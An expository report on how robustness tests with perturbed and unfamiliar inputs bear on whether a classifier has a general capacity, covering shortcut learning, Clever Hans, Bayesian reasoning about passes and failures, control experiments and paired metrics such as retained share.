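# Robustness to perturbed and unfamiliar inputs as evidence that an AI classifier has a general capacity

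## What benchmarks test, and what a shortcut is

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. An image classifier might label a photograph "cow" or "camel", and a text classifier might label a news article "real" or "fake". A language model also works as a classifier when it chooses among given answers, as in a multiple-choice exam. In a robustness test, researchers give a classifier altered or unfamiliar inputs and record whether its answers are still right. They do this partly to predict failures in practical use and partly to find out whether a model with a high score has a capacity, meaning a general ability, such as recognising objects, that should work on any input that calls for it.

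Developers usually build a classifier from inputs that people have labelled, which they divide at random into a training set and a test set. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs match the labels in the training set. The developers then run the model on the test set, which was not used in training. The percentage of test inputs it labels correctly is its accuracy. A benchmark is a shared test set with an agreed scoring method, so that different groups can compare their models. A benchmark score measures performance, which is how the model did on those items, whereas the ability the benchmark is named after is a competence, something internal to the model.

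Suppose the collection holds photographs of cows and camels, with most of the cows on grass and most of the camels on sand. Training might produce a model that responds to the animal's shape, or it might just as easily produce one that labels green pictures "cow" and beige pictures "camel". *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents this case as a thought experiment, which draws on earlier tests with real photographs. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran three pictures of cows through a commercial image tagger. For cows on an alpine pasture, it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a beach scene, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal, and for another seaside picture, the closest label was "mammal".

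Besides the three illustrative photographs, the same paper reports measurements from camera traps, which are motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild. Beery, Van Horn and Perona trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest. It mislabelled 19% of animal pictures from those locations and 41% of those from nine new locations in the same region. When they cropped each picture to the animal, the two error rates fell to 8% and 20%. The error rate still more than doubled at new locations, so the wider scenery was probably only part of the problem. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also change with location.

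### Why an ordinary test set cannot separate two rules

Test items are in-distribution when they come from the same source and process as the training items. Randomly splitting one dataset into training and test items guarantees this. Items from a different source or process are out-of-distribution.

Suppose an in-distribution test has 500 photographs of cows and 500 of camels, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. A rule that labels any animal on grass a cow and any animal on sand a camel gets 950 right. A rule that goes by the animal's shape, and misjudges one animal in twenty because of an awkward pose, also gets 950 right. Both would still score about 95% on a million such photographs. If every cow were on sand and every camel on grass, the grass rule would score zero, while the shape rule would still score about 95%.

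The random split is part of the problem. Arjovsky and colleagues point to MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, whose makers shuffled the contributions of different writers so that the training and test sets would hold similar mixes. This shuffling discards the record of which patterns hold from one writer to the next. Similarly, photographs of cows might show grass behind 80% of the animals in one country and 90% in another. That difference is a hint that grass is not part of what makes an animal a cow, but the hint is lost when the photographs are pooled and shuffled.

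Such ties are common in practice. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of one image network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the arbitrary choices in training. The copies averaged 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's ordinary score poorly predicted its score on the pixelated ones. This is called underspecification, which means that the training data and the ordinary test don't determine which of many equally good rules the training procedure will return.

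The effect is starker in language models. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed in the starting weights of their final layer and in the order of the training examples. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. McCoy et al. then tested them on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would score 50%. A researcher who trained only one copy could not have told from its benchmark score how well it would do on these pairs.

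### Shortcuts and the nested sets of decision rules

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but "fail to transfer to more challenging testing conditions". They place them in a series of nested sets, each smaller than the one before:

- All possible decision rules. Most are useless even on the training data, such as a rule that outputs "cow" whenever a picture contains a white pixel.
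- Rules that fit the training set. Some of these merely overfit: a rule that memorised every training photograph would be perfect on those and no better than guessing on new ones.
- Rules that also pass the ordinary, in-distribution test. The grass rule belongs here, and so does the shape rule.
- Rules that also pass out-of-distribution tests. Here Geirhos and colleagues put the intended solution, and the grass rule drops out.

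A shortcut is a rule that passes the ordinary test but fails where the intended rule would still work. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. A network could therefore pass the ordinary test by using shape, the number of white pixels, or position. A simple network with three fully connected layers learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters put the shapes elsewhere. A convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors all over the image, could not have learned the position rule. Whether a model learns a shortcut that the training data allow therefore depends partly on the model's design.

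Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution in this scheme is "in the eye of the beholder". *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) argues more generally that people judge whether a correlation is spurious by what they want the model for, not by a fixed statistical criterion. For example, a model that relied on grass would be useful to someone who wanted to map likely grazing land from photographs. The innermost set also depends on which out-of-distribution tests people have thought to run. A rule that looked for brown and white patches might pass a test with cows on beaches and fail on a black cow. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out that a model can also get a high out-of-distribution score by accident.

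There is also no agreed formal definition of a shortcut, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) proposes one that splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks during training, but carries none once the model is in use. This fits a case that D'Amour and colleagues cite, in which a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks may reflect things a doctor knew that the photograph did not show, in which case a model must use them to get the best possible score on the ordinary test. The cow example does not meet the formal definition if the animal's shape already determines the label, because the grass then adds no information.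 A model that relied on grass alone would still have taken a shortcut in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues. Their looser definition covers both cases, and this report uses it from here on.

A score can also mislead because of contamination, which means that test items, or close variants of them, were in the training data. Contamination removes the separation between the nested sets, because a model can then pass the "unseen" test with memorised answers as well. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of a 2025 lecture, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell lists contamination and shortcuts among the reasons benchmark results overstate what models can do.

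Contamination and shortcuts can occur in the same benchmark. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) audited a popular collection of real and fake news articles on which even simple classifiers score above 0.98 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. Under a random split that ignored duplicates, 19.4% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set. When Verma removed the duplicates, the topic field and the name of the news agency that had supplied all the real articles, F1 fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814, so contamination explained little of the score. Verma attributes the rest to house style, since the real and fake articles came from different publishers. Models trained on the collection did little better than chance at ranking true and false claims in a separate benchmark of short political statements, though some of the drop may be due to the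 change of format.

### Clever Hans

The same problem arose with Hans, a horse that belonged to a Berlin schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten. Hans answered questions in arithmetic, reading and music by tapping a hoof, and in 1904 a commission of thirteen people found no trickery. *Clever Hans*, by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, describes tests of whether the horse could answer when nobody present knew the answer. Pfungst showed Hans cards with numerals that no person present could see. Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 such tests, compared with 98% of 42 tests in which the questioner knew it. For addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that no person could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right, and 29 of 31 when the men repeated the problems knowing the answers.

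Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans was right in 2 of 35 tests when he could not see the questioner and in 89% of 56 tests when he could. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort does not explain the failures. The cue was the questioners' posture: they leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and, without knowing it, jerked their heads up when the count reached the right number. To confirm this, Pfungst asked for the sum of 3 and 4 and stayed bent until the horse had tapped 14 times. Hans stopped there instead of at 7. This is better evidence than the drop in accuracy, because a confused or distracted horse would also have made mistakes, but only a horse following the questioner's posture would have stopped at 14.

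In an earlier attempt with smaller blinders, the observers could not tell in 39 of 108 tests whether Hans had peeped at the questioner, and he was right in 72% of those 39. Von Osten counted them as tests without sight, which made it look as if the horse needed no visual signs. Passing an altered test therefore proves very little if the alteration removes the cue only some of the time.

### Where altered inputs come from

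Researchers get altered inputs for testing classifiers in four main ways. They can apply a corruption, which is a synthetic degradation such as noise or blur over the photograph of the cow, chosen without regard to the model. They can collect new data by photographing other cows in other places or by changing the procedure for gathering pictures. They can run an adversarial search, trying small changes to an input until one makes a particular model err, and the resulting input is called an adversarial example. Or they can make a targeted edit, which changes a single chosen feature, for instance by cutting out the cow and pasting it onto sand.

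The choice of test affects what a failure means. Error under corruption is an average over damage that wasn't designed to fool the model, whereas an adversarial example is close to a worst case for one model and may not affect others. D'Amour and colleagues show this mathematically for a simplified neural network. A small shift in the inputs, chosen to harm one trained copy, roughly tripled that copy's error but hardly affected another copy with the same score on ordinary inputs. A targeted edit is paired with its original, so the experimenter can see whether the model's answer to that item changed, which an average over a whole test set would hide.

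### What a competent solver should do

An altered input, whatever its source, calls for one of three responses. A meaning-preserving change leaves the correct answer unchanged and still possible to find, so a competent solver should keep its answer. A meaning-changing edit is a small alteration that makes a different answer correct, so the solver should switch. An information-removing change deletes what a competent solver needs, so the solver should fail, dropping to chance accuracy. The table applies each to a photograph of a cow on grass.

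| Change | Competent solver | Grass rule | Rule that always outputs "cow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning-preserving: move the cow to sand | "cow" | "camel" | "cow" |
| Meaning-changing: put a camel in the cow's place | "camel" | "cow" | "cow" |
| Information-removing: erase the cow, keep the grass | no basis for an answer | "cow" | "cow" |

Stability is good only when a change to the input preserves its meaning. The rule that always outputs "cow" is perfectly stable but recognises nothing. The grass rule keeps its answer in exactly the two situations where the answer should change. Geirhos and colleagues call this excessive invariance, and report that some networks keep their answer even when almost everything a person would use to judge the input has changed. The doctor and lawyer sentences are another example. Any sentence follows from itself, but swapping the subject and object in the second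 copy changes the correct answer to "does not follow". The copies of BERT that scored near 0% on such pairs were treating shared words as proof that the second sentence followed from the first.

Pfungst's tests of Hans were meaning-preserving because they removed a cue but kept the information the task required. The questioner could no longer see the numeral on the card, but Hans still could, so a horse that could read would have lost nothing it needed.

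A classifier that still succeeds when the information it needs has been removed may be relying on a shortcut. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) cites models that output "ox" for a picture of nothing but green pasture. Verma trained a classifier on only the topic field of the news collection, without any article text. It scored a perfect 1.000 because the real and fake articles had no topic labels in common.

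The pasture result establishes that a model has learned to associate grass with cattle, but it does not establish how much that association matters when an animal is in view. A person who had to name an animal for an empty pasture would probably say "cow" too, and would still recognise a cow on a beach. Verma's perfect score shows that anyone can solve the benchmark without judging truth, but a model given only the text of the articles may solve it in a different way.

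The boundaries between the three kinds also depend on the question and on how strong the change is. Turning the photograph grey preserves the answer to "which animal is this?" but removes the answer to "what colour is it?". A little blur leaves a cow recognisable, but with enough blur nobody could tell the cow from the camel, and a model that still got the answer right would be suspect.

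## How a robustness test bears on whether a model has a capacity

A tutor whose student does well on arithmetic tests will normally conclude that the student has learned arithmetic. If the student then scores no better than chance on other teachers' tests, the tutor has reason to think again. Perhaps the student cheated, or perhaps the tutor kept reusing questions and the student memorised the answers. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, use this story to introduce what they call the robustness strategy. They are writing about whether language models have minds, but the inference is the same for a classifier that labels cows:

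1. If a model has a capacity, it should perform robustly on any type of task for which that capacity is enough.
2. The model fails on some task of that type.
3. So confidence that the model has the capacity should fall, because the capacity is no longer the best explanation of the model's successes.

People who can add still get some sums wrong, so premise 1 can only mean that a capable model will seldom fail. A failure therefore lowers our confidence that the model has the capacity, but doesn't prove that it lacks it. It also weakens the evidence from earlier successes. If a classifier fails to recognize a cow on a beach, it is less likely that its correct labels for cows on grass were all based on the animal.

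Researchers often also want to infer the capacity from success on altered inputs. The robustness strategy doesn't justify this inference, which needs the further premise that a model without the capacity would probably have failed. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) warn that one completed test does not establish a capacity and one failure does not prove that it is absent.

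### How passes and failures change the odds

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change in confidence. For two competing hypotheses:

odds after the result = odds before the result × (probability of the result if the model has the capacity ÷ probability of the result if the model uses a shortcut)

The numbers here are invented. Before any testing, the two hypotheses are equally likely. A model passes a test if it scores above a threshold that the researchers fixed in advance. A model with the capacity passes the ordinary, or clean, test with probability 0.95, and a model with the shortcut passes it with probability 0.90. On the altered test, the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.20. Under either hypothesis, the two test results are independent.

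Passing the clean test raises the probability of capacity only from 0.50 to 0.51, because both kinds of model usually pass it. If the model also passes the altered test, the weight for capacity is 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.8075 and the weight for the shortcut is 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18. The probability of capacity is 0.8075 ÷ (0.8075 + 0.18), or about 0.82. If the model fails the altered test, the weights are 0.95 × 0.15 = 0.1425 and 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72, and the probability of capacity falls to about 0.17.

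These results depend on the quality of the altered test. Suppose the training data already included similar alterations, such as photographs of cows on sand. A model could then have learned a second shortcut for sand, and might have a 0.80 chance of passing the altered test without the capacity. Passing both tests would leave the probability of capacity at about 0.53. Suppose instead that the alteration makes the task so hard that even a capable model fails 60% of the time. Passing the unaltered test and failing the altered one would then leave the probability at about 0.44, close to where it started.

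| Altered test | Pass rate with capacity | Pass rate with shortcut | Probability of capacity after a pass | Probability of capacity after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works as intended | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| Alteration was in the training data | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Alteration hampers a capable model | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.44 |

Passing a test that hampers capable models is still some evidence that a model has the capacity, because a model relying on the shortcut would fail four times out of five. A test that uses a familiar alteration provides almost no evidence, whether the model passes or fails.

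The result also depends on the starting probability. Someone who began at 0.10 that the model has the capacity would reach only 0.33 after two passes on the well-designed tests. Passing a further altered test with the same probabilities would raise 0.82 to 0.95, but only if that test were independent of the last one. Another thousand photographs of cows on sand would not be independent, since a rule that classifies the first batch correctly will probably classify the second correctly too.

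The calculation also assumes that the only alternative to the capacity is the shortcut the researchers had in mind. Suppose half of the starting probability for a shortcut belongs to a different shortcut, and a model using it would do as well on the altered test as a model with the capacity. Two passes then bring the probability of capacity to 0.63 instead of 0.82. The possibility of such a shortcut is probably the main reason to discount a pass in practice.

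### Conditions for a telling test

Passing a robustness test is strong evidence that a model has the capacity if a model relying on a shortcut would rarely pass. Failing is strong evidence that it lacks the capacity if a model that has it would rarely fail.

The altered input must still contain enough information to classify it. Otherwise even a capable model can only guess, and its failure is not evidence that it lacks the capacity. Researchers can check this by giving the altered inputs to people, though a person may also fail for reasons that would not affect a model.

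For a robustness test to be evidence of a general capacity, the alteration must be unfamiliar to the model. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, give an example involving policies, which are models that turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. The benchmark SimplerEnv tests policies in a simulator, but they are usually trained on data from real robots, so a high score can suggest that a policy generalises from one setting to the other. X-VLA, a broadly trained policy with 900 million parameters, succeeded in 92 of 96 trials. Jiang and colleagues then trained small policies of 22 million parameters, one per task, on demonstrations recorded in simulation under conditions very close to the official test. Together these succeeded in 91 of 96. The benchmark does not restrict training data, so the score alone cannot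 establish whether a policy generalised from real robots to the simulator or was trained on simulated data.

It is hard to say how unfamiliar an input must be to test for a general capacity. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss false-belief tests, in which a model must predict where a character will look for an object that someone has moved without the character knowing. If the original test was in the training data, a version with new names is barely a new question. A different story whose characters are mistaken in different ways is a better test, but there is no agreed point at which a variation becomes new. People also rely on prior exposure when they solve problems, so a test that had to be entirely unlike earlier experience would be unfair to them too.

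A robustness test can rule out a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on the altered input. Pfungst's small blinders did not meet this condition, because Hans could sometimes see around them. For a classifier, the experimenter can check the condition by building a model that has only the shortcut and running it on the altered set. One such model is given the background with the animal cut out. If the shortcut-only model passes, the set cannot rule out the shortcut.

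Finally, the alteration should not make the task harder in ways other than the one being tested. A cow cut out of one photograph and pasted onto sand has an unnatural outline and mismatched lighting. If a classifier fails on this image, the cause may be the pasting rather than the sand. Pasting the same cow onto a different patch of grass controls for this. If the model succeeds on the new grass but fails on the sand, the pasting did not cause the failure.

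### Competence without performance

The most common objection to arguments from failure is that a system can have a capacity and still fail a test of it for other reasons. Cognitive scientists have separated competence from performance in this way since Noam Chomsky's work on grammar in the 1960s. A child who understands false beliefs may fail a test of them because the wording confuses her. Infants under about nine months did not search for a toy under a cloth, so Jean Piaget thought they did not know that hidden objects still exist. Later researchers suggested that the infants knew but forgot to search, or could not coordinate the movements. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020, as van Duijn and colleagues report, that comparisons between people and machines should make the same allowance.

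Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models in only one direction. Researchers readily accept that a model can succeed at a task without the relevant competence, but they treat its failures as showing that it lacks that competence. Millière and Rathkopf define competence here as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard of a task under ideal conditions, and they describe three kinds of obstacle that can hide it.

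A model can have a capacity and still fail a test that also demands an unrelated skill. Hu and Frank (2024) tested whether language models were sensitive to grammar. The models often did worse when asked which of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" was the better sentence than when Hu and Frank compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two sentences. Answering a question about grammar requires a skill separate from tracking grammar.

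A second obstacle is too little computation. Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a model that can repeat an internal processing step as many times as the experimenter chooses. One test item described someone who tried to make lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, but had to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few steps, the model favoured "jars" as the missing word. With more steps and the same parameters, it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

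The third is interference inside the model. Nanda and colleagues studied small networks that learned modular addition, the arithmetic in which 11 o'clock plus two hours is 1 o'clock. A network could contain a general method for these sums and still do badly on new ones, because answers it had memorised earlier in training interfered with its output. Performance on new sums improved when further training removed the memorised answers.

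These cases are persuasive because researchers found the competence in another way. Hu and Frank found it in the model's probabilities, and Geiping and colleagues found it in the answer the model gave after more steps. Without such evidence, an appeal to hidden competence would excuse any failure. In the example above, the objection raises the chance that a capable model fails, say from 0.15 to 0.60, but whoever makes the objection has to justify the higher number. The justification should also yield the prediction that the model will succeed if the obstacle is removed and the shortcut remains unavailable.

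Removing an obstacle from a test can be contentious. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people beat language models at matching verbs to their subjects across several nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models received only the sentences. When Lampinen (2023) put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. This makes the comparison fairer. A sceptic could object that the examples taught the models a new pattern rather than revealing a skill they already had, but the same objection applies to the people's practice.

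### Letter counting and human illusions

Language models used to be notorious for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". A language model receives text as tokens, which are common fragments of words, rather than as letters, so "strawberry" might arrive as "str", "aw" and "berry". Grzankowski and colleagues compare the resulting error to a limit of perception, and say it does not support strong conclusions about the model's cognitive abilities. This seems right about counting in general. An experimenter could check by putting spaces between the letters, so that each letter is likely to become its own token. If the model then counted correctly, it originally failed because it lacked access to the letters. It would still be unable to count letters in ordinary text, which is the ability that would matter to somebody who wanted to use it as a proofreader.

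Grzankowski and colleagues also point out that people make systematic errors, yet no one concludes that they cannot think. In the Moses illusion, many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's. Language models make a similar mistake on an old riddle in which a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon then says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when the experimenter had changed the riddle so that the mother died, or had stressed that the surgeon was a man. In both cases, the familiar question seems to have triggered the familiar answer.

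The parallel with the Moses illusion weakens the claim that such an error shows a model cannot reason at all. It gives less support to the claim that the model has a particular capacity. When people fall for the illusion, we still think they can read a question properly because we have plenty of other evidence that they can, including that they usually see the mistake once someone mentions it. For a model, that other evidence is often in dispute. Grzankowski and colleagues offer the comparison only as suggestive, and concede that people may be less vulnerable to the altered riddle than models are. Experimenters could make the comparison more informative by measuring how often people and models make the error, and whether a warning prevents it.

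### How finely to define a capacity

Premise 1 also requires deciding which tasks the capacity should cover. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the specificity problem, and illustrate it with belief. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts something they believe. If that discomfort is part of what belief is, a system without it has no beliefs. On a very loose definition, even a chess computer has beliefs. Similarly, "recognising cows" might or might not include recognising them in cave paintings, in thermal images, or from directly overhead, so critics can always add harder cases and defenders can always narrow the definition.

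The dispute is easier to resolve if the researchers state the range of changes before they run the test. Robustness is best understood as a relation between something that should stay stable and something that changes. A full claim also specifies how large the change may be and how much the stable thing may move in response. For example, somebody could refute the claim that a classifier's accuracy falls by no more than five percentage points when the background changes to any landscape where farmers keep cattle. Nearly every model fails under some change, so a claim without a range, such as "this classifier is robust", is either false or empty. The acceptable loss depends on the use, and would be smaller for a medical diagnosis than for a spam filter.

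Some failures count against a capacity under almost any definition. CALVIN is a robot benchmark in which a policy carries out chains of five instructed tasks at a table. The blocks on the table start in varied positions within a set range during training, but always start in the same positions in the official test. Jiang and colleagues drew new starting positions from the training range and changed nothing else. The average number of tasks that X-VLA completed fell from 4.17 to 3.14. This failure counts against the capacity because the new positions were no stranger than those in training.

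Behaviour can also be stable without being successful, so a capacity requires stable success. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines behaviour as robust if it is insensitive to minor changes in the surrounding conditions, including conditions that never arise. He imagines a traveller using a map of Toronto with the compass reversed, who would reliably get lost and so would be robust in this sense.

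The definition should not require a model to work as a person does, a requirement Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism. A network that adds by a general method is competent at addition, even if no human has ever used that method. A network that looks up memorised sums is not, because it has nothing to apply to a new pair of numbers. A strange method is therefore not proof of a shortcut, and should be judged by whether it still works across the stated range.

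### Capability as success when the model "tries"

Many philosophers analyse human ability by saying that a person can do something when they would succeed if they tried. In a version for machine learning, a model "tries" to do a task when its output is best explained as aimed at that task, which doesn't attribute a will to the model. The model is capable of the task if there are some background conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever it tries in this sense.

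An experimenter can test whether a model is attempting a task by altering the input. Suppose the experimenter tells a language model to answer 59 to everything, then asks for the sum of 42 and 17. The model answers 59, which is correct. If the experimenter changes 17 to 18, a model that was adding would answer 60, while a model that was following the instruction would still answer 59. Rewording the question without changing the numbers should not change the answer of a model that adds. An answer counts as an attempt at the task only if it changes when the question's meaning changes and stays the same when only the wording does.

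The full procedure is to collect answers to many questions, discard those that fail this check, and see how often the remaining answers are right. It would discard every correct label from the grass rule, because the rule gives the same answer when the animal changes. The rule's high score on the ordinary test would then be no evidence of a capacity to recognise cows.

The conditional account deals with much of the competence objection by referring to background conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates the system under evaluation from its operational context, which includes its settings, its tools and the amount of computation it may use. On the conditional account, a capable model needs to succeed in only one suitable context. Researchers may therefore give each model the prompt that suits it best, which is fairer than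 giving every model the same prompt. Writing the answer into the prompt would not make a model look capable, because its outputs would then fail the check for trying.

The account is weak when a model rarely counts as trying. If only five answers in a thousand pass the check, and all five are right, it would be rash to credit the model with a general capacity. For some tasks, such as translation, it is also hard to find any change to the input that is clearly irrelevant. And no test of behaviour can distinguish between two methods that give the same output for every possible input.

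For this last problem, researchers have to look inside the model. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence, using a story in which Maxi's chocolate is moved from a blue cupboard to a green one while he is away. At the behavioural level, researchers ask the model where Maxi will look. At the representational level, they check whether the model's internal activity encodes where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, separately from where it really is. At the mechanistic level, they alter the encoded belief and see whether the answer changes to match. Van Duijn and colleagues consider mechanistic evidence the strongest, but it is scarce, partly because it requires access to a model's parameters.

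Evidence beyond the score can also clarify what a failure means. Van Duijn and colleagues describe work by Vafa and others (2024), who trained models on taxi rides in Manhattan. The models predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but their performance collapsed when the researchers introduced valid but unlikely detours. That result alone might have meant that detours were an unusually hard test. But the researchers also reconstructed the street map implied by the models' predictions, and it was full of impossible streets and flyovers. This makes it much more plausible that the models lacked a coherent map even before the detours.

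### Control experiments

Altering the test is one way to rule out a shortcut, and psychologists who study infants and animals have long experience of it. Mitchell draws on their methods in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* to propose six principles for evaluating AI:

- Watch for your own tendency to see human qualities in the system.
- Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and design control experiments for other strategies that could produce the same behaviour.
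- Test new variations of the items.
- Ask what mechanism produced the performance.
- Separate performance from competence.
- Analyse the errors, and treat negative results as results.

Mitchell thinks the advice about control experiments may be the most important, and that AI researchers largely ignore it. Clever Hans is one of her examples. Another is a dispute over whether infants prefer helpful characters. In a 2007 study, infants watched a round puppet with googly eyes try and fail to climb a hill. A triangle pushed it up in one episode, and a square pushed it down in another. Almost all the infants then reached for the triangle. The researchers, who had run controls for simpler explanations such as a preference for upward movement, concluded that infants judge others by how they behave.

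In 2012, Scarf's group noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top, and never bounced in the episodes with the unhelpful square, so the infants may have just liked the bouncing. The group repeated the experiment with the climber bouncing at the top of the hill after being helped, at the bottom after being hindered, or in both places. The infants tended to choose the character from the episode with the bounce, and split evenly when both episodes had one. This is a better test than removing the bounce altogether, because the infants might then have shown no preference simply because the show was duller.

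Hamlin, the first author of the original study, replied in 2015 with new experiments. These suggested that Scarf's group had changed the scene in subtle ways that may have stopped infants from seeing that the climber had a goal. This is the objection that an altered test hampered a capable solver. In 2024, a replication across 37 laboratories, with many more infants, found no significant preference for the helper. If infants do not reliably choose the helper even in the original scene, which is the clean test, there is no success for either hypothesis to explain. Mitchell presents this sequence, in which each group tried to find flaws in the previous explanation, as a model of how a field should work, and says such exchanges are rare in AI.

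### Building a model that lacks the capacity

A control experiment can also keep the test the same and change the model. Jiang and colleagues did this with LIBERO, a benchmark for robot policies that are supposed to follow written instructions. In March 2026 alone, 79 papers reported results on it. To find out whether a high score required understanding the instructions, they built a policy with no component for processing language. It had about 90 million parameters, far fewer than most of the leading policies. LIBERO's instructions come from a fixed public list, so the policy received a learned code for each instruction instead of its words.

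| LIBERO suite | Success rate of the policy that could not read | Best published success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| Object | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Goal | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| Long | 92.4% | 98.8% |

The Bayesian example used an assumed probability that a model with a shortcut passes the clean test. Jiang and colleagues came close to measuring that probability. On three of the four suites, a policy without the capacity does about as well as the best existing policies, so a high score there is hardly any evidence of an ability to understand instructions. The policy had information about which task to perform, but it could not work this out from a sentence and could not have followed an instruction that was not on the list.

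Jiang and colleagues are careful not to infer that a model lacks a capacity just because it could have passed the test without it. Many people who pass a written driving test can drive, even though somebody could pass by memorising the answer key. Similarly, policies that score highly on LIBERO may well understand instructions, but the benchmark does not show whether they do.

The policy did much worse on other benchmarks. It succeeded in 60.4% of trials on the standard version of RoboTwin 2.0, where the best published result was 95.8%, and in 18.8% on RoboCasa, where the best was 79.2%. On SimplerEnv it never succeeded. Jiang and colleagues take these scores as evidence that the shortcut is absent from these benchmarks. But the scores do not establish that the benchmarks require reading, because the policy was also smaller and had none of the large-scale robot training that many of its rivals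 had. A fairer control for reading alone would replace only the language component of a leading policy with the list of codes.

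## Measuring what changes between original and altered inputs

When a classifier labels an original and an altered version of every item, it gives two answers per item, and most of the common metrics count these pairs in different ways. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 photographs, 100 from each of ten classes, and then a blurred copy of each one. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts such pairs into five response states. The counts in this table are invented.

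| Response state | Original | Blurred copy | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained correctness | right | right | 760 |
| Harmful flip | right | wrong | 140 |
| Correction | wrong | right | 40 |
| Persistent error | wrong | wrong, same label | 30 |
| Changed error | wrong | wrong, different label | 30 |

### Accuracy drop, relative accuracy and retained share

The classifier gets 760 + 140 = 900 originals right and 760 + 40 = 800 blurred copies right, so its accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. The accuracy drop is the difference, 10 percentage points. Relative accuracy is the ratio, 80 ÷ 90, or 88.9%. The retained share, R, is the percentage of above-chance performance that survives the alteration:

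R = 100 × (s_altered − c) ÷ (s_clean − c)

Here s_clean and s_altered are the accuracies on the original and altered inputs, and c is the accuracy of guessing, which is 10% for ten classes of equal size. R is therefore 100 × 70 ÷ 80, or 87.5%.

The accuracy drop makes weak models look more robust than they are. A model that starts at 15% on these ten classes can lose only five points before it reaches chance. Relative accuracy adjusts for the starting point, but it counts lucky guesses as retained performance. A model that falls from 90% to 50% on a two-way question has a relative accuracy of 56%, although it now does no better than chance and its R is 0.

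The choice between relative accuracy and retained share also matters with real data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed all the nouns from benchmarks that ask whether one sentence follows from another. The language model RoBERTa fell from 87.8% to 72.8% on MNLI, which has three possible answers, and from 70.8% to 54.0% on RTE, which has two. The relative accuracies are similar, at 83% and 76%, but the retained shares of above-chance accuracy are 72% and 19%, because 54% on a two-way question is close to guessing. The 72% doesn't count in RoBERTa's favor, however. Removing the nouns often removes information needed to answer, so a high retained share is suspicious here, whereas a competent solver would achieve one after a little blur.

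R is erratic when the clean score is close to chance, because the formula then divides by a small number. Another model, ModernBERT, scored 58.7% on RTE and 48.9% without nouns, which gives an R of −13%. But on a test of 277 items, a score 1.1 points below chance is probably noise. The value of c must also be chosen carefully when the classes are unequal. On one set of yes/no questions about biomedicine that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used, always giving the more common answer scores 64.9%. If c were set at 50%, a model that had fallen back on that answer would seem to retain some of its ability.

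The drop in accuracy from 90% to 80% looks worse as an error rate, which doubles from 10% to 20%. Mean corruption error, a standard score for corrupted images, averages a model's error rates relative to those of a reference model. Effective robustness compares accuracy on altered inputs with what the model's ordinary accuracy predicts. Accuracy under attack is the model's accuracy after a search for the most harmful change to each input.

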